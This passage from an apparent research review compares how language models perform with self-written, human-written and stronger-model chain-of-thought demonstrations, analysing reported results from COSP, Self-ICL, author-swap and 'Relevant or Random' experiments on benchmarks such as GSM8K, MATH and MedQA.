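Familiarity with the task may also matter. Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 200 addition problems in base 5, which rarely appear in ordinary text. The model scored 24% with its own worked examples and 27% with fixed ones. The gap is too small to be conclusive, but it is consistent with a generally capable model having trouble writing examples for an unfamiliar task.

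*Self-ICL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) split the process into more steps. The model first writes three new questions, then answers each in a separate call. It then receives all three questions with their answers, followed by the test question. In the main comparison between models, the examples contained answers but no rationales. The test had 5,511 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard.

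| Model | No examples | Self-generated examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 (text-bison-001) | 37.8% | 38.8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 48.5% | 49.7% | 1.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 50.8% | 53.9% | 3.1 |

The gain rises with the starting score, but GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct gained much less than text-davinci-003 despite starting only 2 points lower. Chen and colleagues suspected that it was worse at following the format and wrote more invalid questions. Its results on individual tasks support this. On Web of Lies, a yes-or-no task where guessing would score about 50%, it scored 15% without examples and 38% with its own. On a task about judging causes, its score fell from 42% to 12% when it used its own examples. Changes this large probably have more to do with the form of the answers than with reasoning.

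Chen and colleagues tested the version with rationales only on text-davinci-003, so there is no comparison between models for that version. Accuracy rose from 53.2% with an instruction to reason to 55.5% with examples the model generated itself.

### Choosing examples by agreement

Consistency-based self-adaptive prompting, or COSP, tries to keep a weak model's mistakes out of the prompt without using known answers. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Self-Adaptive Prompting*, tested it on three models. It works as follows:

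1. The model answers each test question seven times, with only an instruction to reason.
2. A program keeps the rationales that lead to the most common answer to each question. It then selects five demonstrations, favouring questions on which the model's answers agreed.
3. The model answers each question seven more times with these demonstrations in the prompt. The most common of all 14 answers is the final one.

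The program measures disagreement by normalized entropy. If m is the number of answers sampled and p is the share that gave a particular answer, then:

> disagreement = −Σ p log p / log m

The sum runs over the different answers. The result is 0 if all seven answers agree, 0.31 if they split five to two, and 1 if they are all different. The program also penalizes repetitive rationales and demonstrations that are too similar to each other. In one case, a correct but repetitive demonstration led the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM to repeat its first sentence instead of solving the problem.

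The table compares COSP with an instruction to reason and with five hand-written demonstrations. Every method used a vote among 14 answers.

| Model and test | Instruction only | COSP | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, GSM8K | 10.2% | 8.7% | 16.7% |
| PaLM 62B, GSM8K | 20.9% | 30.2% | 30.3% |
| PaLM 540B, GSM8K | 68.5% | 71.9% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3, average of six tests | 38.3% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
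| PaLM 62B, average of six tests | 55.9% | 66.3% | 66.4% |
| PaLM 540B, average of six tests | 80.3% | 83.8% | 83.0% |

On GSM8K, the method's gains over the instruction alone are −1.5, 9.3 and 3.4 points from the weakest model to the strongest, so the middle model gains most. Compared with hand-written demonstrations, the differences are −8.0, −0.1 and 7.6 points, which rise steadily with ability. The 7.6-point gain is partly due to a weak baseline, since hand-written demonstrations did worse than the instruction alone for PaLM 540B.

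The gains averaged over six tests follow a third pattern. GPT-3, the weakest model, gained the most over the instruction, at nearly 16 points, and PaLM 540B gained the least. Most of the other tests were easier than GSM8K, so GPT-3 could produce useful demonstrations for them. On MultiArith, for example, its accuracy rose from 50.3% to 80.7%.

This suggests comparing each model's ability with the difficulty of the task. The following table groups the 18 results, from three models on six tests, by the model's accuracy when given only the instruction.

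| Starting accuracy | Number of results | Average gain from COSP | Share of errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 2 | 3.9 points | 5% |
| 25–60% | 7 | 16.7 points | 31% |
| 60–80% | 6 | 7.8 points | 26% |
| Above 80% | 3 | 2.1 points | 23% |

The gain in percentage points clearly peaks at middling accuracy. Above that, the share of errors eliminated falls only slightly, so much of the decline in the gain comes from having fewer errors left to fix. The least accurate models had plenty of errors left, so their small gain has a different cause. However, that group contains only two results, both from GSM8K.

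Wan and colleagues examined the one case where COSP did worse than the instruction, GPT-3 on GSM8K. The problems were so hard for the model that most of the selected demonstrations were wrong. GPT-3 scored 16.7% with five hand-written demonstrations and 17.7% when the researchers added three generated ones.

They also found that bad demonstrations hurt weaker models more. Auto-CoT, which selects questions without checking whether the answers agree, reduced PaLM 62B's accuracy on MultiArith from 67.2% to 9.4% but raised PaLM 540B's from 95.2% to 99.0%. The larger model's mistakes were more often slips in a single step, while smaller models were more likely to produce gibberish or misunderstand the question.

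A follow-up method, universal self-adaptive prompting (USP), extends the idea to other tasks, most of them without rationales. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* that USP raised PaLM 62B's average on classification tasks by 2.8 points and PaLM 540B's by 5.6. On tasks with short answers, the gains were 5.7 and 8.3 points. They suggested that larger models are better at using good demonstrations.

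The larger model started only about 4 points ahead on both groups of tasks, so it had room to improve. Its advantage may therefore reflect a greater ability to learn from examples. On the classification tasks, though, both models gained less than 1 point over human-labelled examples drawn at random from the training data, and most of the results provide little evidence about reasoning. On BIG-Bench Hard, where USP did use rationales, it raised the score of a newer model, PaLM 2-M, from 49.5% to 54.2%, compared with 60.4% for three human-prepared demonstrations.

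### AutoReason and help from a stronger model

*AutoReason* (Sevinc and Gumus, 2024) reported large gains for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only GPT-4 used its own reasoning. In both cases, GPT-4 broke the test question into steps and wrote a rationale, and the model being tested then gave the final answer. GPT-3.5 therefore worked from a stronger model's partial solution to the same question.

The tests were StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several unstated steps, and HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from Wikipedia.

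| Model and test | Plain prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt | AutoReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, StrategyQA | 55.0% | 70.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4, StrategyQA | 71.6% | 76.6% | 91.6% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 61.6% | 58.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 73.3% | 63.3% | 71.6% |

GPT-4 gained more than GPT-3.5 over the chain-of-thought prompt on StrategyQA, while GPT-3.5 gained more on HotpotQA. Each score averages three runs of 20 questions, so the standard error is about 4 to 6 points. GPT-4's drop from 73.3% to 71.6% on HotpotQA is a difference of one question in 60. The results suggest that a weaker model can use a stronger one's reasoning, but they don't measure how well the weaker model could have written its own.

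### Evidence from newer models

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) still describes the advantage of analogical prompting as particularly clear in larger models such as GPT-4 and PaLM 2, but the original results do not support this. PaLM 2 gained 1 point or less over fixed examples in mathematics, and the only evidence for GPT-4 is the set of 50 programming problems.

More recent small models are much more capable than text-curie-001 and text-davinci-001, on which the method failed. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B would both count as strong models by the standards of the 2023 experiments. In tests by Ye and colleagues, both scored a few points higher on GSM8K with their own demonstrations than with hand-written ones.

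Fixed examples may also be too weak a baseline for such models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested several ways of retrieving worked examples on GSM8K and MATH, with models including Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B. In most cases, eight retrieved examples did no better than an instruction without examples, and changing the number of examples seldom helped. If human-written examples no longer help these models, a result showing that self-generated examples outperform them is weak evidence that self-generated examples help.

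*Strategy-Induct* (2026) separates writing a prompt from using it, but its prompts were task instructions instead of worked examples. Prompts written by Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B sometimes lowered the accuracy of the models that used them, while those written by Llama 3.1 405B often raised it. The quality of the prompts was more closely related to how well the model that wrote them performed the task than to its size, so a small model that is good at a task may write better prompts for it than a larger model that is not.

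## Same model, different authors: human, self-written and stronger-model reasoning

An author swap tests how well a model writes demonstrations, separately from how well it uses them. The experimenter keeps the target model, the example questions and their answers the same, and changes only who wrote the rationales.

Let A(t, s) be the accuracy of target model t when it reads rationales by source s. For one target model, two comparisons are possible:

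> gain over human rationales = A(t, t) − A(t, human)
>
> gain over a stronger model's rationales = A(t, t) − A(t, stronger model)

Most of the experiments described so far tested whether the gain over human examples is larger for stronger models. That comparison doesn't show whose rationales work best for a particular model. A weak model may gain less from its own rationales than a strong model does from its own, and still do better with them than with the strong model's.

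### Clinicians and GPT-4

Nori and colleagues tested GPT-4 on MedQA with rationales from two sources. Each prompt had five fixed demonstrations, and GPT-4 answered each question once, without the retrieval and voting that Medprompt also uses. It scored 83.8% with rationales that clinicians had written for Google's Med-PaLM 2, and 86.9% with rationales it had written itself. The difference of 3.1 percentage points is about 39 of the 1,273 questions. Its standard error is about 1.4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

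One of the example questions concerns a marathon runner with rib pain and asks which muscle would help correct the movement of the fourth and fifth ribs. The clinicians' rationale is simply that the pectoralis minor is the only one of the four options attached to those ribs. GPT-4's rationale is more than twice as long. It names the muscle mainly responsible for the movement, notes that this muscle is not an option, and explains how the pectoralis minor could pull the ribs down.

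Nori and colleagues offered two explanations for why GPT-4 scored better with its own rationales than with those written by clinicians. GPT-4's rationales may suit its particular strengths and limitations, or the clinicians' rationales may contain hidden assumptions that don't hold for every MedQA question, while GPT-4's are more neutral. With another target model, GPT-4's rationales should lose much of their advantage under the first explanation but still be better under the second. The researchers did not try them on a weaker model, so their result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

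Length is another possible cause. GPT-4's rationales were generally longer and used smaller reasoning steps, which may have led it to reason more fully on the test questions. It would have been fairer to ask the clinicians for equally detailed rationales, or GPT-4 for short ones. It is also unclear from the description of the experiment whether both sets used the same five questions. If they did not, some of the difference could come from the choice of questions.

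*Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* (2022) reports an earlier experiment that kept the questions the same. Researchers wrote rationales for four to six questions per task and had the largest PaLM model write alternatives. They then replaced the human rationale for one question at a time, keeping the human rationales for the rest. PaLM's versions often gave better results. However, PaLM wrote each one with the human rationales for the other questions in its prompt, so it had human examples to follow.

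### Five models as authors and readers

*Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning* (Zhao, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports a fuller test, with five models as both authors and readers. Each model received questions with their correct answers and wrote an explanation of each answer. The researchers discarded an explanation if the model could not reach the correct answer with its help. They kept 94% of the explanations from Llama 2 13B and Mistral-7B, and 98% of those from GPT-3.5.

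The table shows each model's accuracy when given five demonstrations from each author. The scores are apparently for MedQA, since GPT-3.5's results with human and self-written rationales match its MedQA scores elsewhere in the paper. Bold scores are for models given demonstrations they wrote themselves.

| Target model | Written by people | By Llama 2 7B | By Llama 2 13B | By Mistral-7B | By Phi-3-mini | By GPT-3.5 |
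|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.3% | **30.6%** | 30.2% | 25.1% | 18.7% | 18.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 31.4% | 32.2% | **35.5%** | 34.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.2% | 40.8% | 41.1% | **44.2%** | 40.7% | 43.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 53.3% | 49.1% | 55.3% | 54.4% | **57.1%** | 57.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.6% | 51.2% | 56.9% | 53.5% | 57.1% | **57.5%** |

Four of the five models did best with their own rationales, and the fifth, Phi-3-mini, scored 0.6 points below its best result with its own. All five did better with their own rationales than with human ones, by 3.3, 4.1, 6.0, 3.8 and 1.9 points from top to bottom, with the smallest gain for GPT-3.5. So weaker models can gain at least as much as stronger ones when they write only the reasoning.

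The advantage of a model's own text over GPT-3.5's is much less certain. It is 1.1 points for both Llama 2 13B and Mistral-7B, which is less than the standard error of about 2 points for a difference between two scores. The exception is Llama 2 7B, which scored 18.1% with GPT-3.5's rationales, 12.5 points less than with its own and 10 less than with none. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to produce a usable answer. GPT-3.5's text may have disrupted the model's output more than the model's reasoning.

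Results from the other four models give a rough estimate of how much a model benefits from having written the rationales itself. Across these four, accuracy averaged 48.6% with a model's own rationales, 47.0% with those of the other three, and 44.6% with human ones. About 2.4 points of the 4-point advantage over human rationales come from using text written by one of these models, and the other 1.6 from using the target model's own.

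Among these four sources of rationales, the strength of the model that wrote them made little difference. The four models given the rationales averaged between 46.7% with Mistral-7B's and 48.2% with GPT-3.5's. But rationales from a model that is too weak can work less well than human text. With Llama 2 7B's rationales, the same four models averaged 43.3%, lower than with human text.

### Quality or fit?

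These results bear on two rival accounts of what makes a rationale useful. One is that a sound, clear and complete rationale should help any model. If only this kind of quality mattered, the same author would be best for every model. The other account is that a rationale should resemble the way the target model reasons and writes, so that the model can easily continue in the same manner. If only this fit mattered, every model would do best with its own text, however weak its reasoning.

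Zhao and colleagues suggest that examples work best when they resemble reasoning in the target model's training data, and that the model's own explanations are a good guide to what that reasoning looked like. To test this, they measured how much wording each author's rationales shared with the target's own. Accuracy rose with similarity, especially in the four stronger models. But each correlation rests on only a handful of authors, and the human rationales were the least similar and among the least effective, so anything else that made the human text less useful would produce the same pattern.

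Zhao and colleagues tested fit more directly by changing the author's style. They trained Mistral-7B on 500 of the target model's explanations before it wrote any demonstrations. With Phi-3-mini as the target, accuracy rose from 54.4% to 59.3%. This supports the idea of fit, but Phi-3-mini scored only 57.1% with its own rationales, and an imitation can hardly fit it better than the original. The 2.2-point difference could be chance, but GPT-3.5 also scored about 4 points higher with the retrained Mistral-7B's rationales than with its own, so the imitations probably had some other advantage as well.

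Variety may be one such advantage. GPT-3.5 wrote five different explanations for each example, and the researchers put one of them, chosen at random, in each prompt. The model's accuracy rose from 57.5% to 59.6% on MedQA, from 53.2% to 56.6% on a second set of medical questions, and from 58.5% to 59.7% on StrategyQA. GPT-3.5 both wrote the explanations and answered the questions, so a better match between the model that wrote the explanations and the model that used them can't easily explain these gains.

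Other evidence for fit comes from stronger models that explain things to weaker ones. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023), the stronger model tailored its explanations by predicting how the weaker one would respond. These helped more than untailored explanations from the same model. In most of the experiments, however, the explanations were about the question the weaker model had to answer, so, as with AutoReason, it received direct help instead of an example to learn from. The explanations also improved its answers to later questions that came without explanations, which is closer to what a demonstration does.

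The quality of demonstrations still matters when the model wrote all of them itself. Ye and colleagues tested a stricter filter than the answer check. They turned each rationale into a short program, applied its method to similar questions with different details, and kept the rationale only if the method also worked there. Accuracy on DROP, a reading test that involves counting and sorting, rose from 75.0% to 80.9% for Llama 3 8B and from 72.7% to 80.5% for Qwen2.5-7B.

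Some of this gain came from the programs included in the new demonstrations rather than from better reasoning. Adding programs without the stricter filter raised the scores to 78.0% and 79.2%. The filter added the remaining 2.9 points for Llama and 1.3 for Qwen. On GSM8K, the full method improved on the ordinary answer check by only 0.2 points in both models, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

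### Swapping authors in long prompts

Chung and colleagues made the strongest claim for fit. They compared authors on school mathematics, competition problems and questions about detective stories, using prompts with many more demonstrations. The reasoning models were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and the others included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B. The procedure was as follows:

1. Each model wrote ten rationales for every example question, with enough randomness for them to differ.
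2. The researchers made one set from rationales with correct answers and another from rationales with wrong answers. Qwen3 models were seldom wrong, so for them the researchers used the first of the ten rationales, whether right or wrong.
3. The target model received its own rationales, those supplied with the dataset, or those of a stronger model. Qwen3-14B was the stronger author for Qwen3-8B, and Qwen2.5-14B for Llama 3.1 8B.

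These experiments are the basis for two conclusions mentioned earlier. Models do best with their own rationales, and Chung and colleagues reported that this holds even when some of the answers are wrong. The advantage over the dataset's rationales also shrinks as models improve, which they illustrated by comparing Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-14B.

They then repeated part of the work with a new selection of examples, averaging over five random orders. The exact figures from this repeat only partly support the conclusions. The next table gives the Qwen3 models' accuracy on number theory problems from MATH.

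| Number of demonstrations | 8B, dataset's rationales | 8B, own | 8B, written by 14B | 14B, dataset's rationales | 14B, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83.5% | 83.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 89.3% |
| 32 | 85.2% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 88.1% | 92.2% |
| 64 | 88.0% | 91.1% | 88.2% | 88.9% | 93.3% |
| 128 | 86.9% | 88.5% | 81.2% | 91.2% | 94.4% |

Both models did better with their own rationales than with the dataset's at every length, but the stronger 14B model gained more, averaging 3.7 points against 1.8 for the 8B model. Using its own rationales eliminated about a third of the 14B model's errors, compared with an eighth for the 8B model. The test has only 540 questions, so the difference between the two gains could be due to chance, and it is unclear whether the advantage of self-written rationales shrinks or grows between these two models.

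The comparison with the stronger author is also mixed. Qwen3-8B did better with Qwen3-14B's rationales at 16 and 32 examples, by 2.6 and 2.1 points, and better with its own at 64 and 128, by 2.9 and 7.4 points. Most prompts contain fewer than 16 examples, and if the pattern extends to those, a stronger author may be the better choice.

For the models that are not reasoning models, the repeat used geometry problems and only self-written rationales with wrong answers.

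| Number of demonstrations | Llama 3.1 8B, dataset's rationales | Llama, own (wrong answers) | Llama, written by Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B, dataset's rationales | Qwen, own (wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23.6% | 35.6% | 33.5% | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| 32 | 22.2% | 35.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% | 59.7% |
| 64 | 26.0% | 35.6% | 35.6% | 57.7% | 60.8% |
| 90 | 32.8% | 36.1% | 33.5% | 57.4% | 59.5% |

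Llama gained an average of 9.7 points from its own failed solutions, while the stronger Qwen model gained 2.1. This fits the claim that weaker models depend more on familiar reasoning, but the two models come from different families. Llama's score with the dataset's rationales was also unusually unstable. With 32 examples, its standard deviation across example orders was 8 points, compared with about 1 point for Llama's own text.

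Much of Llama's gain may have come from the form of its answers rather than from reasoning. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the known one after some tidying up. The dataset's solutions use a compact mathematical style, and Llama may have struggled to produce answers in the right form after reading them. Its own solutions, even the wrong ones, would have shown it a form it could easily reproduce.

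Qwen2.5-14B's rationales also raised Llama's accuracy. Averaged over the four prompt lengths, Llama scored 26.1% with the dataset's rationales, 34.2% with Qwen's and 35.8% with its own. Using Qwen's rationales therefore gave 8.1 points of the 9.7-point gain, and using Llama's own added only 1.6 more. The results from Zhao and colleagues are similar in that whether a model wrote the text matters more than which model wrote it.

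Zhao and colleagues likewise found that wrong answers did little harm. They gave GPT-3.5 randomly chosen wrong answers to explain and used the explanations as demonstrations. The model's accuracy on the three tests was 0.2 to 0.6 points lower than with explanations of the right answers.

### One rationale for every question

If wrong solutions can work this well, the target model may be making little use of the reasoning. Chung and colleagues tested this on geometry problems. They kept every example question and its correct answer, but replaced all the rationales with the one from the first example, which was irrelevant to the other questions. This preserved the prompt's general form but removed most of the useful reasoning.

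| Model and number of demonstrations | Matching rationales | Same rationale throughout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 16 | 57.6% | 57.6% | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, 128 | 67.0% | 65.8% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, 16 | 66.2% | 67.0% | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, 128 | 73.07% | 70.56% | −2.5 |

The drop at 128 examples is weak evidence that models learn procedures from the rationales, though Chung and colleagues took it as direct evidence. MATH's test set has 479 geometry questions, so Qwen3-14B lost 12 correct answers and Qwen3-8B lost six. The standard error of the difference is about 3 points if the two scores are independent. It is smaller when both prompts are tested on the same questions, but probably not small enough to make a loss of six answers convincing.

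Even if the drop is real, both models kept most of their accuracy without matching rationales, and with 16 examples they lost none. The content of the rationales therefore seems to have made little difference to these reasoning models in shorter prompts. This weakens both accounts of a good rationale, since neither sound reasoning nor a familiar way of reasoning can help much if the model hardly uses the rationale. Simpler influences, such as the length and layout of the examples, remain possible.

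### Large numbers of model-written rationales

Long prompts need more worked solutions than people can easily write. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues proposed reinforced in-context learning, which fills the prompt with model-written rationales that have passed an answer check. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports that they found this outperformed ordinary prompts across a wide range of example counts. The 2025 paper used a version in which the model sees the correct answer before it writes the explanation. This takes less computation because one attempt per question is usually enough.

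*From Few to Many* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 16 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, using up to 75 examples per task. It compared two Google models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Demonstrations | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 74.2% | 67.8% |
| All self-written rationales | 74.1% | 70.3% |
| Only those that pass the answer check | 79.6% | 80.3% |

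The answer check added 5.6 points for Pro and 10.0 for Flash. Each model read only its own text, so how well the text suited the model can't alone explain the improvement. Pro's own rationales didn't raise its accuracy on average unless they were checked. Flash, the smaller model, reached about the same accuracy as Pro with the check. When Pro explained known answers instead, its accuracy was 78.7%, nearly as high as with checking.

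These gains do not necessarily contradict the results from Chung and colleagues, because the baselines differ. Chung and colleagues showed that wrong self-written solutions can work better than a dataset's correct ones, while Wan and colleagues showed that correct self-written solutions work better than a mixture of correct and wrong ones. These findings can both be true if a model follows its own style more easily but still learns more from correct examples. The Gemini comparison included no human-written rationales, so it does not show how well they would have worked.

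Wan and colleagues also searched for the most useful subset of the rationales that had passed the check. Replacing the full set with this subset raised average accuracy by 5.8 points for Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model that started at 60.3%, but by only 0.7 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which started at 88.5%. The three other models, including the two Gemini models, gained between 1.4 and 2.5 points. Mistral NeMo had the most errors to correct, but it may also have had more bad rationales to remove.

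The researchers then had each model rewrite the whole set, using its best examples as a guide. Accuracy rose from 82.1% to 84.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro but fell from 66.1% to 61.0% for Mistral NeMo. A second search among the rewritten rationales raised Mistral NeMo's accuracy to 67.6%. The weaker model could evidently produce some useful rationales, but needed an outside procedure to find them.

### Recent comparisons with human and stronger-model text

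Ye and colleagues more recently tested self-written and hand-written rationales on small models. The table averages scores on five mathematics tests: GSM8K; SVAMP, a set of reworded elementary problems; and three versions of GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K-style problems and can add conditions. The last two models listed are reasoning models.

| Model | Instruction only | Hand-written | Self-written, with answer check | Gain over hand-written |
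|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.6% | 65.2% | 68.8% | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.8% | 78.5% | 81.0% | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.1% | 80.5% | 85.9% | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.1% | 78.7% | 86.8% | 8.1 |

Self-written demonstrations did better in 19 of the 20 individual comparisons. The large gain for Qwen3-8B is partly due to a poor baseline, since the hand-written demonstrations did worse than a bare instruction.

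However, the two sets of examples differed in how they were selected as well as who wrote them. The hand-written set was the same for every test question, while a search procedure picked the most similar self-written examples for each one. The gain therefore includes any benefit from more relevant example questions.

On reading and logic tasks, the same design gave the opposite result. Over six tests, replacing hand-written demonstrations with self-written ones lowered the average from 68.2% to 61.7% for Llama 3 8B and from 66.0% to 64.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. In most of these tests, the hand-written demonstrations came from the task itself and the self-written ones came from DROP, so the questions again differed. But on DROP, where the self-written demonstrations did match the task, Llama still scored 1.5 points lower and Qwen 6.5 points lower. A model's own demonstrations are therefore not always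 better for it than human ones, even after an answer check.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* tested the opposite idea, that newer models need examples written by a stronger model. It gave Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, or by Qwen2.5-Max. These solutions generally worked better than eight standard examples but seldom beat an instruction with no examples. One exception was the 72B model, which did better on MATH with six solutions by Qwen2.5-Max. The experiment did not include self-written solutions, so it shows only that a stronger model's examples can improve on the usual ones.

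In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a study of training methods, models were given a correct solution written either by themselves or by Qwen3-32B. The choice of author made little difference, while adding a wrong solution to the correct one consistently reduced accuracy. However, the solutions were for the question the model then had to answer. A model that has the right answer in its prompt doesn't need to learn a method from the solution, so the author probably matters less here than in an ordinary prompt.

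### Why weaker models do better here than in analogical prompting

Weaker models gained from their own rationales in most of these experiments, but the weakest models in the analogical prompting experiments gained nothing over fixed examples. In an author swap, the model gets a real question and usually the answer or an answer check. In analogical prompting, Yasunaga and colleagues had the model make up the problems too, so there were no known answers.

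Comparing methods that supply different parts of the example gives a rough test of whether this explains the results.

| Method | Example questions | Correct answers | Weak model and test | Self-written minus hand-written or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical prompting | Invented | Not available | text-davinci-001, GSM8K | −1 |
| COSP | Supplied | Not available | GPT-3, GSM8K | −8.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Supplied | Shown to the model | Llama 2 7B, MedQA | +3.3 |
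| Ye and colleagues | Supplied | Used as a check | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | +2.9 |

The lack of known answers seems to have been a bigger problem for GPT-3 than having to invent questions. COSP's examples used real test questions, but GPT-3 still did much worse with them than with hand-written examples because it had answered most of the questions incorrectly. The two methods with known answers produced gains. The Gemini results also support this explanation, since the answer check alone made a large difference with the same model and questions.

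The rows also differ in model ability and test difficulty. Llama 3 8B is far better at GSM8K than the models that failed at analogical prompting, so its gain doesn't contradict those results. Llama 2 7B is the best example of a weak model that benefited, but its 3.3-point gain is less than two standard errors.

Known answers aren't always essential either, since Llama 3.1 8B did well with its own wrong solutions. None of these studies ran the experiment needed to settle the matter, which would give one weak model both real and invented questions, each with and without known answers, and compare the results with those from human rationales for the same questions.

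## Does it matter whether the examples are correct or relevant?

A model's own examples may fail because they contain mistakes or because they aren't relevant enough to the question. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, tried to separate these causes by changing a few words of the analogical prompt. One version asked GPT-3.5 for problems relevant to the test question, as Yasunaga and colleagues had done. Others asked for random problems of the same kind, random problems of any other kind, or biology problems. A fifth asked for problems that were "n/a" to the question, and the model wrote simple ones such as solving 2x + 5 = 10. In every version, the model wrote its examples and then solved the test question in the same output.

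| Examples requested | GSM8K | MATH | Five BIG-Bench Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 71.5% | 33.3% | 63.2% |
| "N/A" | 75.5% | 36.1% | 61.9% |
| Random, same kind of problem | 75.1% | 36.3% | 60.4% |
| Random, any other kind | 76.3% | 34.1% | 56.4% |
| Biology | 75.3% | 34.6% | 61.7% |

Relevant examples performed worst on both mathematics tests and best on BIG-Bench Hard. The standard error of a difference is about 2 points on both GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, so neither gap between relevant and random examples is conclusive alone. The GSM8K result is more reliable because it held with a reworded prompt, with three examples instead of five, and with two other models. On BIG-Bench Hard, about half of the lead over random examples comes from a single task about the timing of events.

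The model followed the instructions. The relevant examples had an average similarity of 0.54 to the GSM8K question, compared with 0.30 for the random mathematics problems and 0.06 for the biology problems, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

Qin and colleagues did not test a prompt without examples. In other experiments, GPT-3.5 scored 73% to 76% on GSM8K with only an instruction to reason, which is about what it scored with Qin and colleagues' random examples. The random examples may therefore have had little effect, while the relevant ones lowered the score. Yasunaga and colleagues reported 77.8% for relevant examples with GPT-3.5-turbo, so the result also seems to depend on the model version or the details of the prompt.

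### Replacing the answers

Relevant examples tend to be harder to solve. For a question about sums of three-digit numbers in base 7, GPT-3.5 produced a "relevant" puzzle about reversing digits in an unknown base, while its random example was about drawing marbles from a bag. Qin and colleagues manually checked 50 examples of each type for MATH. The model had correctly solved 62% of the relevant examples, 72% of the "n/a" ones and 86% of the random mathematics problems. The 24-point difference between relevant and random problems is nearly three standard errors.

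To find out whether these mistakes caused the lower scores, they ran a repair test:

1. They took the examples from GPT-3.5's output and placed them in a new prompt, before the same test question.
2. They replaced the answers in the examples with GPT-4's, which were mostly correct.
3. In a separate version, they replaced the answers with random numbers.

| Examples | GSM8K, original answers | GSM8K, GPT-4's | GSM8K, random | MATH, original answers | MATH, GPT-4's | MATH, random |
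|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 71.2% | 75.2% | 70.0% | 37.0% | 44.4% | 36.0% |
| "N/A" | 73.8% | 75.6% | 72.0% | 39.8% | 41.2% | 38.0% |
| Random mathematics | 72.0% | 75.6% | 68.4% | 39.2% | 40.0% | 37.8% |

Repairing the examples with GPT-4's answers raised accuracy in all six cases, with the largest gain, 7.4 points, for relevant examples on MATH. Qin and colleagues concluded that the examples' accuracy matters and their relevance does not. On GSM8K, the three types of example perform almost equally once repaired. But on MATH, the repaired relevant examples beat the repaired random ones by 4.4 points. Although that gap is only about 1.4 standard errors with 500 questions, it suggests that relevant examples can help more on hard problems if their solutions are correct.

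The random-number results fit less well with the idea that accuracy is the key factor. Correcting the 38% of relevant MATH examples that were wrong raised the score by 7.4 points. If the benefit were proportional to the share of correct answers, making the other 62% wrong should have lowered the score by about 12 points, but it fell by only 1. A random number at the end of an otherwise sound explanation evidently does little harm. GPT-4 may have supplied better explanations as well as better final answers, in which case the corrected examples were partly the work of a different model.

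A remedy that takes less computation is to have the model write a few random problems once, check them by hand, and use the same set for every question. With GPT-3.5, a mathematics set of this kind scored 75.7% on GSM8K and 36.8% on MATH, and a biology set scored 77.9% and 34.9%. The biology set is partly relevant to mathematics, since two of its five problems are calculations, one about the probability of white flowers and one about a fish population that doubles every month. Repeating one mathematics problem instead of using several lowered the scores slightly, to 73.8% and 36.2%.

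### Do weaker models lose more from their own mistakes?

The fixed, checked set of mathematics problems appears to help weaker models more. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Examples | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, written in the same output | 45.1% | 69.5% | 71.5% |
| Random mathematics, written in the same output | 50.9% | 72.6% | 75.1% |
| Fixed, checked mathematics set in the prompt | 55.5% | 75.8% | 75.7% |
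| Gain from relevant to fixed set | 10.4 | 6.3 | 4.2 |

The fixed set also moved the examples from the model's output to its prompt, so the model no longer had to write them. The result therefore doesn't show on its own that the weakest model had suffered most from its own mistakes. The repair test, which Qin and colleagues ran on two of the models, separates the effect of the mistakes from the effect of writing the examples.

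| Relevant examples | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Written in the same output | 45.1% | 71.5% |
| Moved to the prompt, mistakes included | 56.2% | 71.2% |
| Moved to the prompt, with GPT-4's answers | 60.8% | 75.2% |

Moving the examples raised Llama 2's score by 11.1 points and left GPT-3.5's almost unchanged. Replacing the answers then added 4.6 points for Llama 2 and 4.0 for GPT-3.5. Llama 2 did as well with its own unchecked examples in the prompt as with the fixed set, so mistakes aren't needed to explain its 10.4-point gain.

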